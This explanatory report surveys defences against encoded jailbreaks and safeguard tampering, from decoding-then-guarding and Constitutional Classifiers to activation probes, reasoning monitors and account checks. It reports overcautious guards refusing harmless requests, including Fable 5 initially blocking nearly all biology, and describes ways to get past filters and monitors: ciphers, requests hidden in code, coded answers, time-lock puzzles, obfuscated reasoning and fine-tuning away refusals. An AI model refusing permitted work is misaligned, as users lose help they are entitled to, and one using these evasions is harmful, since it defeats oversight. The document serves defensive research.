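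Glarou and Jaggi then added active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. For their largest model, undoing the protection then took 2.09 million tokens of text instead of 0.1 million, about 20 times as much. The benefit grew with model size, and in the smallest model the increase was about threefold. General ability barely changed, but the largest model lost slightly more of its biology knowledge than it did with filtering alone.

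Even 2.09 million tokens is only about the length of 15 to 20 novels, which an attacker could process quickly. Glarou and Jaggi have shown a large relative improvement in small models, but we don't yet know whether it continues in a model the size of GLM-5.2.

### Training refusals to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make refusals harder to remove, either by simulating tampering during safety training or by disrupting the model's internal processing of harmful requests. The results have been poor. Hossain and colleagues included five versions of a Llama model with such defences among their 21 models, and all five also ended up above 0.74.

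Studies of new defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues in which the best result in independent tests was several hundred steps. The people who invent a defence may not try hard enough to break it, or may test only one training setup. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials of each attack on each model to avoid these problems.

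The benchmark focuses on refusals and doesn't test models that lack the dangerous knowledge, so it isn't evidence against filtering that knowledge out of pretraining data. It does suggest that developers shouldn't count on refusal training to keep working after they release a model's weights.

### Decisions before release

Because tampering is so effective, testing only the unmodified model underestimates the risk of releasing it. A developer can also train a copy to be as harmful as possible, in a secure setting, and measure what it can do. The original model's refusals matter less if the altered copy is no more useful to an attacker than existing models. If the copy is much more useful, even reliable refusals in the original are a weak argument for publishing its parameters.

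Such a test has to measure ability as well as willingness. Hossain and colleagues found that some tampering produced models that complied with harmful requests but lost much of their competence. A poor result also doesn't prove that a model is safe, because someone else may find a better way to train it.

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own service, where it can log misuse, patch weaknesses and withdraw the model, or gives a few outside researchers early access. It publishes the parameters later, if at all. This gives the developer more time to find problems, but it helps only if the developer acts on them, and publication can't be undone. DeepSeek had advance warning from the public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2, yet the same text still worked on V4-Pro. According to The Next Web, Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

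### Filters at hosting companies

Hosting companies can still filter a model's inputs and outputs after its developer has lost control of the copies. They see the traffic, hold the customers' accounts, and can add a guard model without changing the main one. The Next Web reports that the French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language.

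Filters run by hosting companies protect only the services that use them. A customer can move to a less strict host or rent a server and run the model there, and security firms may prefer a service that doesn't interrupt their legitimate work. These filters are therefore most useful against casual misuse and against people who can reach a model only through somebody else's application. They must also be able to interpret encoded text.

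### The case for openness

Open-weight models have advantages that a hosted service can't fully match. AISI notes that organisations can run them without sending data to the developer and adapt them to their own needs. The developer can't suddenly change or discontinue a copy that a hospital or a small business depends on. Open release also prevents a few companies from controlling all access to the technology.

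Open weights also help safety research, because researchers can examine what happens inside a model or guard instead of only querying it. AISI uses open-weight models in some of its safety work, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could try to break them.

The disagreement is sharper over security. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems built to stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

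Epoch AI's research on the Firefox browser supports Papadatos's concern about speed. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users, for about $1,000 per attack. Browser developers could use the same model to find weaknesses first, but they would still have to get the fixes to every user.

Withholding a model does little good if people can already download an equally capable one, and it deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool. The decision matters far more for the first open-weight model with a seriously dangerous ability, because its developer can't recall it if the harm turns out to outweigh the benefits.

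## Decoding the input before the safety check

The recover-and-reguard defence restores encoded input to plain text, then runs the service's safety check on the result. This allows a guard model that can't decode Base64 to classify a Base64 request. The defence needs no retraining and no access to the chat model's parameters, so a hosting company can add it to any model it serves.

### How recover-and-reguard works

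A full version has six steps:

1. Normalise the characters. The service makes a copy of the message, replaces look-alike letters with ordinary ones and removes invisible characters.
2. Look for passages that may be encoded, such as a long run of characters that all belong to the Base64 alphabet.
3. Try known decoders on each passage, then try them again on the results, up to a fixed depth.
4. If no decoder works, ask a language model to restate the message in plain language without answering it. The model can also transcribe any text in images.
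5. Run the guard on both the original message and the recovered text.
6. Combine the verdicts. The simplest rule is to block the message if the guard flags either version.

If the message passes the safety check, the chat model receives the original message, not the decoded text. A decoding error can therefore cause a wrong verdict, but it can't garble a harmless question that passes.

Suppose a visitor to the library's website types "What does this say?" and pastes the line of Base64 from the start of this report. The line has 36 characters, a multiple of four, and all of them are in the Base64 alphabet, so the service tries its Base64 decoder and gets "When does the library open?" The guard flags neither version, and the chat model answers.

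Base64 is often hard to detect because ordinary words can be valid Base64. The word "openings", for example, consists of eight characters from the Base64 alphabet and decodes to six bytes of nonsense. The service therefore has to check that the decoded result looks like language before sending it to the guard.

Standard decoders are fast and exact, but they handle only the formats on their list. A language model can also restate a request written as a logic problem, for which no standard decoder exists. But the model is slower, may misread the message, and could follow an instruction in the message instead of restating it.

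### The experiment in *Blind, Not Weak*

In *Blind, Not Weak* (July 2026), Zhang and colleagues tested a version that uses no standard decoders. The chat model itself transcribes any image and restates the request in one or two sentences, and the guard checks the restatement. In the full version, the guard also checks the text from before the restatement, and a flag on either blocks the request.

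The researchers applied the eleven disguises to 100 harmful requests. Five of the disguises were text: set theory, formal logic, classical Chinese, Base64 and program code. The other six put the request into an image, for example in faint or partly covered lettering, or scattered across a grid of unrelated questions. The targets were Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, two small open-weight models that accept images. GuardReasoner-VL was the only one of the five guards that could process images.

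An attacker who fails with one encoding can try another, so the main measure counts a request as broken if any of the eleven encodings works. If one encoding breaks two requests out of ten and another breaks two different ones, each has a success rate of 20 per cent, but together they break 40 per cent. Without a guard, the encodings had an average success rate of 27 per cent on Qwen, but at least one of the eleven worked for 89 per cent of the requests.

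To measure wrongful refusals, the researchers used 300 requests as text and 300 as images from OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of harmless requests that models often refuse. Even with no guard, Qwen refused 26 per cent of them and InternVL3 refused 60 per cent. Refusal rates in ordinary traffic would probably be much lower than the ones below.

### Gains on images, losses on code

When the four text-only guards received a transcript of the images, they blocked 67 to 90 per cent of the harmful requests the images contained, up from none. The next table shows the percentage-point change in blocking when the guard received the raw transcript, in a run on Qwen that separated the steps.

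| Guard | Harmful images | Harmless images |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | +84 | +69 |
| Qwen3Guard | +80 | +70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +70 | +9 |
| ThinkGuard | +69 | +26 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | +17 | +28 |

GuardReasoner-VL gained the least, as expected for a guard that already took the images as input. Llama Guard 3 blocked far fewer harmless images than WildGuard or Qwen3Guard, although all three received the same transcripts.

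Restating the transcripts made the guard, WildGuard, less effective. It blocked 92 per cent of the harmful images when given the raw transcripts, but about 69 per cent when given the restatements. The transcripts kept about 80 per cent of the important words in the original requests, while the restatements kept about 40 per cent.

The models were much worse at restating encoded text. In a separate check, Qwen's restatement conveyed the original request for only 19 per cent of the text encodings, and InternVL3's for 13 per cent. Neither model recovered any requests from Base64. Base64 attacks therefore almost always failed even without a guard, so the experiment can't show whether the defence works against them. An ordinary software decoder would have recovered all of those requests exactly, which is a good reason to try standard decoders before asking a model.

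Restating worked worst on requests hidden in program code, because the model tended to describe what the program did and leave out the harmful request. On Qwen, restating cut Llama Guard 3's block rate for these requests from 94 to 21 per cent. Across all the guards and both models, it raised the code attack's average success rate from 36 to 52 per cent. Checking the original text as well lowered the success rate to 32 per cent, so the guard needs to check both versions.

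### The price of blocking more attacks

The table gives the results for Qwen, in per cent. "Restated" means the guard received only the restatement, and "both" means it also received the earlier text.

| Guard | Harmful requests broken: guard alone | Restated | Both | Harmless requests refused: guard alone | Restated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77 | 68 | 43 | 48 | 62 | 83 |
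| Qwen3Guard | 75 | 68 | 50 | 49 | 62 | 83 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84 | 71 | 63 | 65 | 59 | 85 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 | 78 | 49 | 29 | 33 | 36 |
| ThinkGuard | 79 | 81 | 58 | 44 | 47 | 62 |

Compared with the guard alone, the full defence reduced the share of requests an attacker could break by 17 to 37 points, but increased refusals of harmless requests by 4 to 35 points. Both changes occurred for every guard on both models. With WildGuard on Qwen, the share of broken requests fell by 34 points and refusals of harmless requests rose by 35. With Llama Guard 3, the changes were 17 and about 7 points, a much better trade-off, but an attacker could still break about half the requests.

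None of Zhang and colleagues' 30 main configurations brought the share of broken requests down to 40 per cent, however many harmless requests they refused. In a separate test, rewording the restatement instruction lowered the share of broken requests from 45 to 28 per cent but raised refusals of harmless requests from 63.5 to 78.5 per cent.

Much of this result depends on the code attack. With all eleven disguises included, restating alone produced no statistically reliable improvement in any of the ten combinations of guard and model, while adding the second check did in eight. When the researchers left out the code attack, restating helped reliably in nine combinations and adding the second check in only two. A service that mostly receives text in images might therefore do well enough with restating alone.

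The pattern held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 new requests, though some figures changed by up to 10 points between runs. The defence needed 2.2 times as many calls to the chat model and took 1.9 times as long. These models are small, and a frontier model would probably recover more of the text but cost more per call.

### Are the guards blind or weak?

Zhang and colleagues describe guards as "blind, not weak", meaning that guards miss encoded requests because the requests don't reach them in readable form, rather than because of poor classification. The image results support this well, since the same guards blocked most of the requests when given a transcript.

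The claim fits requests written as program code less well, since most of the guards received the full text and still missed many of them. The researchers say the code blinds the guards, but it would be just as fair to call the guards weak. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard also seem prone to false positives, given how many harmless images they blocked once they could read them.

WildGuard also raises false alarms on text that needs no decoding. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues gave two of these guards 100 harmless plain-text requests, again on subjects close to the harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 23 and WildGuard flagged 45. If a guard flags harmless plain text this often, decoding more messages for it will produce more false alarms.

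The same study gives a good reason to normalise characters first. When the researchers wrote harmful requests in full-width letters, a wide form of the Latin alphabet used in East Asian typing, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 out of 100 and WildGuard blocked none. Standard software can convert these letters to ordinary ones, so WildGuard would then check plain English.

### Other defences for encoded text

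*Blind, Not Weak* also tested two published defences without a separate guard. ECSO converts an image into text so that the model's refusal training applies to it. The attacks succeeded on 86 per cent of requests on Qwen and 95 per cent on InternVL3, about as many as with no defence. SemanticSmooth paraphrases the message several times, gets an answer to each version and returns one that agrees with the majority. With this defence, the attacks succeeded on 81 per cent of requests on Qwen and 83 per cent on InternVL3.

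SemanticSmooth cut the code attack's success rate on Qwen from 59 to 2 per cent, because a summary of a program no longer works as a program. But it raised the success rate of the attack that scatters the request across a grid from 34 to 51 per cent. Recover-and-reguard had roughly the opposite strengths. Combining the two defences lowered the share of broken requests to 30 per cent, but the combination refused 84 per cent of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues tried it with only one guard and one model.

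In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested standard decoders that convert Base64 to plain text, undo simple letter shifts and translate other languages into English before Llama Guard checks the text. They also fine-tuned the guard on jailbreaks, changing 0.05 per cent of its parameters. The study used more than 22,000 prompts and ten kinds of attack, including several that rely on role play instead of encoding.

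| Version | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard alone | 57.65% |
| With decoding | 76.23% |
| With fine-tuning | 91.67% |
| With both | 92.09% |

Decoding improved the ordinary guard considerably but the fine-tuned one by less than half a point. The fine-tuned guard may have learned to recognise these attacks by their appearance rather than their content. If so, it would do well on the same attacks but might also flag harmless Base64; a separate test could check this. Decoding alone doesn't seem to have caused many false alarms, because it also raised Yang and colleagues' combined score, which falls when a guard flags safe prompts.

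Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues propose similar tools in *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, but leave building and testing them to future work. They would use a decoder for Base64, character recognition for words drawn with symbols, another model to reassemble requests split into pieces, and a filter for improbable strings of characters. They expect these tools to be accurate on the attacks they were made for, and a trained detector to cover more kinds of attack but make more mistakes.

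### Why a service can't try every decoder

A service could install 20 decoders and allow for messages encoded up to three times. It would then have to try 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 sequences of three decoders, plus 400 sequences of two and 20 single decoders. If the guard took a twentieth of a second to check each result, checking one message would take about seven minutes.

Many of these chains end early because a Base64 decoder rejects text with characters outside the Base64 alphabet, but a decoder for letter shifts accepts any text. The service can't discard every unreadable result, since a message encoded twice is still unreadable after the first decoding. It has to limit how many decodings it applies in sequence, and it will miss messages with more layers of encoding than that.

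A limit of one or two layers of decoding may be enough for now. FAR.AI's researchers found that models tended to lose the meaning of chained transformations, and an attacker gains nothing from a request the model can't read. The limit will need to rise as models get better at decoding.

Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless messages, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 checks flags a harmless message is:

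1 − (1 − 0.001)^20 ≈ 0.0198, or about 2 per cent

That is nearly 20 times the rate for one check. By the same formula, running the guard on all 8,420 results would flag almost every harmless message. In practice the errors overlap, because the guard is checking versions of the same message. If the same messages caused every error, the rate for 20 checks would stay at 0.1 per cent, so the true rate is between 0.1 and 2 per cent. A service can keep it low by sending the guard only the results that look like language, usually one or two.

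### Rare attacks and common false alarms

Even a low false positive rate causes trouble when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests that look encoded, of which 20 are harmful. Its defence detects 90 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
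| Harmless | 500 | 99,480 | 99,980 |

Only 18 of the 518 flagged requests are harmful, or about 1 in 29. If the service suspended the account behind every flagged request, nearly all the suspended users would be innocent. If 2,000 of the requests were harmful, the defence would flag 1,800 of those and about 490 harmless ones, so most flagged requests would be harmful. A provider can only estimate how many requests are harmful, because it doesn't know how many harmful ones it has missed.

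A sensible response is to send the 518 flagged requests to a larger, slower guard for a second check. If that guard confirmed 90 per cent of the harmful requests and 5 per cent of the false alarms, about 16 harmful and 25 harmless requests would remain flagged. Running the larger guard on 518 requests would cost far less than running it on all 100,000.

The false positive rate in such a calculation has to be measured on harmless encoded text, which few researchers have done. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues searched two widely used benchmarks of excessive refusal and found no mention of encodings, ciphers or Base64 in either.

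Attack tests usually add a sentence announcing that the request is encoded. When Zhang and colleagues added such a sentence to plain text, on two of their four chat models it blurred the distinction between harmful and harmless requests more than the unusual letters did. A fair test should therefore include harmless messages with the same announcement.

### Why a service can't ban encoded text

Programmers, students and multilingual users send encoded-looking text every day, so banning it would block legitimate requests, though it would take less effort than decoding. A programmer debugging a website may paste in a log full of Base64 and ask what went wrong, a student may have a cipher to solve for homework, and a security analyst may need to know what a suspicious email attachment contains.

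Unusual characters often appear in text that isn't encoded. Persian uses an invisible character to keep certain letters from joining, and many emoji contain a different invisible character. Japanese keyboards can produce full-width letters. Several Russian letters look exactly like Latin ones, so software that replaced every look-alike would damage ordinary Russian. The service should therefore normalise a copy for the guard and leave the user's message unchanged.

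A chatbot that refused every disguise in *Blind, Not Weak* would refuse all set theory, formal logic, program code, classical Chinese and pictures of text. It would be of little use to a mathematics student or to someone asking about a photo of a street sign.

The case for restriction is stronger for English written in look-alike letters than for Base64. Zhang and colleagues note an argument that few legitimate users send text in look-alike letters, though they take no position on whether models should refuse it. A service could ask the sender to retype the message in ordinary letters. Most honest users could do that in a few seconds, but a programmer can't retype a Base64 file in English.

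### Encodings that no decoder knows

A user can make up a code and explain it to the chat model during the conversation. Standard decoders won't include this code, and a guard that sees only the latest message can't decode it without the earlier explanation. A model that restates messages might decode it, but only if it reads the whole conversation and is about as capable as the chat model. The service would then pay for two large models instead of one.

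Private codes have probably been less dangerous than this suggests, because the models that Maskey and colleagues tested performed poorly even on some well-known ciphers. The guard did not provide this protection, which weakens as models improve.

A decoding failure shows only that the service couldn't read part of the message. The service can ask the user what the text is, or let the chat model respond and check the answer instead. Blocking every message that fails to decode would bring back the problems of a ban, since compressed files and corrupted data also look like an unknown code.

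### A theoretical limit on filters

Better decoders can't remove the problem entirely. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish every harmful prompt from an innocent one.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of hiding a message that is quick to create but slow to open. One type asks for the remainder when a number *r*, squared *t* times in a row, is divided by *n*:

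r^(2^t) mod n

Here *n* is the product of two prime numbers that only the puzzle's author knows. In a small example, *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77. Someone who knows only 77 starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The author knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can therefore divide the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, by 6 × 10 = 60 and use the remainder, 4, as the exponent instead, which gives 2^4 = 16.

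With numbers hundreds of digits long and millions of squarings, the difference in effort becomes enormous. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't, and hides it in a message that looks innocent.

Ball and colleagues make five main assumptions:

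- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter's developers can query the model while they train the filter, but the filter doesn't have full access to the model's parameters when it is in use.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a message among them, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- Secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but haven't proved.
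- The model is one that looks for these puzzles, opens them and follows the instructions inside.

The last assumption is the furthest from ordinary chatbots. The theorem shows only that such a model can exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody exploited them, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. Some evidence already supports them. According to *Unread or Unenforced?*, Fairoze and colleagues built on a similar result to get past the filters of four production systems.

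Rewriting the prompt doesn't necessarily avoid the limit. In a second theorem, Ball and colleagues consider filters that edit a prompt before passing it on. They show that if a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in generated text, can survive a certain kind of editing, so can a suitably hidden harmful prompt. The theorem doesn't cover edits that would destroy the watermark, so a thorough rewrite might still work, though it could change what an honest user asked.

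The theorems don't rule out most of the defences in this section. A decoder that uses little compute can read Base64, even if it can't solve time-lock puzzles, and a filter that stops common encodings still makes an attacker work harder. The main theorem also doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a company with such a filter would have to make sure the filter was safe, and might as well use it in place of the model.

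The assumption about speed only partly applies to the version of recover-and-reguard in *Blind, Not Weak*, because the chat model does its own decoding. But the proof assumes the model is untrustworthy, and such a model could restate a harmful request as a harmless one. The limit applies to filters outside the model, so Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from such filters alone and has to involve the model's parameters and design.

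## Safeguards that do not depend on recognising the encoding

A service can stop some encoded requests without decoding them. It can train the chat model to refuse them, check the answer instead of the question, or monitor the model's internal activity and the user's account. Each safeguard still has to recognise some sign of misuse, which an encoded exchange can hide.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What it reads | How an encoded exchange can get past it |
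|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the chat model's parameters | Everything the model reads | The training examples didn't include the encoding |
| Output classifier | After the model | The answer | The answer is in code too |
| Exchange classifier | Alongside the model | The request and answer together | The model can decode text that the classifier can't |
| Activation probe | Inside the model | The model's internal activations | The encoding changes the patterns that the probe learned |
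| Reasoning monitor | Between request and answer | The model's written reasoning | The reasoning is in code or omits the harmful part |
| Account measures | Around the whole service | Identity, logs and behaviour over time | Nothing else flags the exchange, so the account looks normal |

### Refusal training on encoded examples

Developers can add copies of a model's refusal training examples in Base64, ciphers and other languages. This requires no extra computation when the model is in use, and every copy of the model keeps the training unless someone removes it.

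The developer also has to add harmless encoded requests. Otherwise the model may start refusing all kinds of unusual text, as Llama-3.1-8B did with look-alike letters.

The best evidence that varied examples help comes from filters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, found that a classifier generally caught more jailbreaks when its training data included more kinds of transformed text. They also measured how much ordinary refusal training helped against prompts from people trying to break a guarded version of Claude. These prompts succeeded 16 per cent of the time on a model with no safety training and 14 per cent of the time on one with it. (The first figure is low probably because many people had reworded their questions until the answers were no longer very harmful.)

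### Checking the answer

An output classifier can catch a harmful answer written in plain English, no matter how the user wrote the request. In Maskey and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard made almost no difference until it checked the output as well as the input.

A guard can get some of this benefit before the model responds by predicting the response. *From static to adaptive* (2025) describes a guard that compares each prompt with a memory of known attacks and also simulates the model's response. When the researchers switched off the simulation, the guard's detection of Base64 jailbreaks fell to 0 per cent, so it apparently relied entirely on the simulated responses to catch them.

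A user can get around an output check by asking for the answer in code as well. A capable classifier may be able to read Base64, but private code words are harder to catch. If a user tells the model to call a dangerous chemical "the library", nobody can understand the answer without seeing the request, even though it is in plain English.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic developed a system with an input classifier and an output classifier. Its "constitution" lists the kinds of content to allow and to block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model without refusals uses this list to write harmful and harmless requests and answers. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and add harmless text from contractors.

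The input classifier is also trained to block requests that try to set up coded communication, which addresses private code words. The output classifier updates its score after every token, and the service cuts off the answer if the score gets too high. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, but may see the start of a harmful one.

In the first human test, 183 active participants tried to find a single jailbreak that would answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a possible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. Participants tried encodings and text in images, but they did best by making questions sound harmless and by getting very long answers that scored well with the automated grader.

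The team traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software error. The output classifier worked correctly, but the service kept sending up to 128 more tokens after it flagged an answer.

The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which wasn't statistically significant. It also increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, reports that this version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent.

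Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. About 340 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. One of the most successful methods was using ciphers and encodings to get past the output classifier.

The demonstration was easier to break than a real service. Participants learned from an automated grader when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week.

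### Reading the request and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found two weaknesses in separate input and output classifiers. Attackers could scatter a request through a long, harmless-looking text for the model to put back together, or make the model answer in terms that could be understood only by reading the request. Both methods tended to make answers worse. On a hard science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under another.

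An exchange classifier checks the request and then checks the answer against it as the model writes, so it can connect a code word in the answer to its definition in the request. It also helps with requests split into scattered pieces, because the model often reassembles the pieces in a form that resembles the ciphers the classifier has already learned to block.

This classifier let through about half as many serious jailbreaks per attempt but cost 50 per cent more to run. A smaller classifier, added to save money, checks all traffic first and passes about 10 per cent of it to the larger one. Only the larger classifier can refuse a request.

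An exchange classifier can still fail if the chat model can decode a cipher that the classifier can't. Cunningham and colleagues built their larger classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5, which couldn't decode some of the ciphers that Opus 4.5 could. The classifier may flag an exchange it can't decode, but then it may also block harmless text such as a programmer's log file.

### Probes inside the model

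A language model calculates thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score for harm. The model has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

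Probes on the chat model's activations are promising for encoded text because they don't depend on a smaller guard model being able to read it. The chat model has to interpret a request correctly to give a useful answer, and its activations may then reflect what the request means.

However, a probe trained on other kinds of text may miss the same meaning in a new cipher. In experiments on guard models, Zhang and colleagues also showed that a probe can seem to detect harmful content when it is only responding to surface features. Cunningham and colleagues' main results combine all kinds of jailbreak, so they don't show how well the probe handles encodings.

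Training a probe to check an answer as it appears has a particular difficulty. A harmful answer often starts with harmless sentences, and treating every token in it as equally harmful would teach the probe to flag those sentences too. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the positions where the probe's score was highest:

weight at position t = e^(z_t / τ) / sum of e^(z / τ) over all positions

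Here *z* is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens, and *τ*, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the formula favours high scores. If an answer had three positions with scores of −2, 0 and 3, their weights would be about 0.6, 5 and 95 per cent. The probe would learn almost entirely from the third position and wouldn't have to treat the harmless opening as harmful. In a harmless answer, the formula gives the most weight to the position where the probe's score is most wrong.

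The best probe missed about 1.4 per cent of the attacks in a set of roughly 7,000 exchanges from human testers. It did almost as well as the classifier built from Haiku 4.5 but flagged more harmless science questions. Averaging the scores of the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

Only someone running the model can use a probe. A hosting company can add one to an open-weight model, but a business that uses a closed model through an API can't.

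### What the successor costs and how well it works

In the final system, a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier. The decision then depends on an average of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The next table compares this system with the earlier designs. A jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

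| System | Computing cost, with separate classifiers as 100 | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1 per cent added computation, down from the original 23.7 per cent. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5 per cent of 23.7 per cent is 0.8 per cent.

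The improvement in safety is less certain because the testers found so few serious jailbreaks. If the final system were no safer than the two classifiers in sequence, testers would still have about a 48 per cent chance of finding one or none in 198,000 attempts. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. But the researchers' version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent of ordinary traffic, and two of the other systems refused less than the final one. So most of the reduction seems to have come from changes made before the researchers added the probe.

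Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak and one serious one, which took 30 hours to find. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. In the small test that Anthropic's researchers published in May 2026, complicated ciphers still got more than half of the harmful biology requests past the company's classifier.

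### Monitoring the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the provider can check this text even if users never see it. Timm and colleagues recommend checking it because it may reveal that the model is about to help with something harmful, even if the answer is encoded. A user can tell the model to write its answer in cipher, but the provider doesn't have to train it to follow such instructions in its private reasoning.

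The biology agent in the May 2026 paper often worked in plain text even when told to stay in cipher, which would help a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. But reasoning can be too short to reveal anything, and a future model may reason in cipher more reliably.

Timm and colleagues expect models to be harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning settings, partly because a monitor has more text to check. However, they didn't compare settings on the same model or measure the effect of monitoring. They also cite a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues whose title includes the phrase "the risks of promoting obfuscation". If a developer trains a model to keep suspicious statements out of its reasoning, the model may go on misbehaving while its reasoning looks harmless.

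### Logs, limits and identity checks

A provider may notice an attack from an account's behaviour even if it can't read the messages. An account that sends hundreds of nearly identical blocks of unreadable text is unusual, and so is one that keeps triggering the classifiers. In its post on the 2025 demonstration, Anthropic suggested investigating users who do this and updating the classifiers if those users had found a weakness.

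Once a provider learns to decode a new cipher, it can also search its logs for earlier attacks that used that cipher. This works only if the provider has kept the messages, which some business customers don't allow, and it comes too late to block answers the model has already given.

Rate limits slow attackers. The testers of Anthropic's final system averaged about 114 attempts an hour, so the 30 hours spent on the serious jailbreak would amount to roughly 3,400 attempts. Under a hypothetical limit of 500 messages a day, one person would need about a week to make that many. This modest delay gives the provider several days to notice the blocked messages. Someone with several accounts could cut the delay to a day or two.

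Identity checks make new accounts harder to get and let a provider give verified professionals more freedom. Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists, with safeguards that allow more biology. But an attacker using a stolen API key benefits from its owner's good reputation. Checks are also hard to add quickly. When the US government restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and had to suspend the model for everyone.

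### The classifiers on Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's classifiers check both users' requests and the model's outputs. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories by how much each kind of help would benefit attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, data theft, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
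| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, reverse-engineering malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

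Anthropic also monitors usage afterwards for patterns of misuse, which could catch some of what the classifiers let through. These classifiers do not cover fraud that does not involve malware.

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocks a safety margin. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A wide margin could help against encodings, because text that a classifier can't read doesn't look clearly safe. But it could also block the harmless Base64 that programmers use every day.

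When a classifier blocks a request, the service sends it to a less capable Claude model. An honest user who triggers a false alarm still gets an answer, although a worse one. An attacker has to get past the classifier to benefit from Fable 5's extra ability.

The biology classifiers show that a wide margin can block many acceptable requests. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that a rewritten constitution and retrained classifier later reduced the number of requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Most of the requests blocked earlier must therefore have been ones that Anthropic was willing to allow. Fable 5 still doesn't handle virology, toxicology or molecular design.

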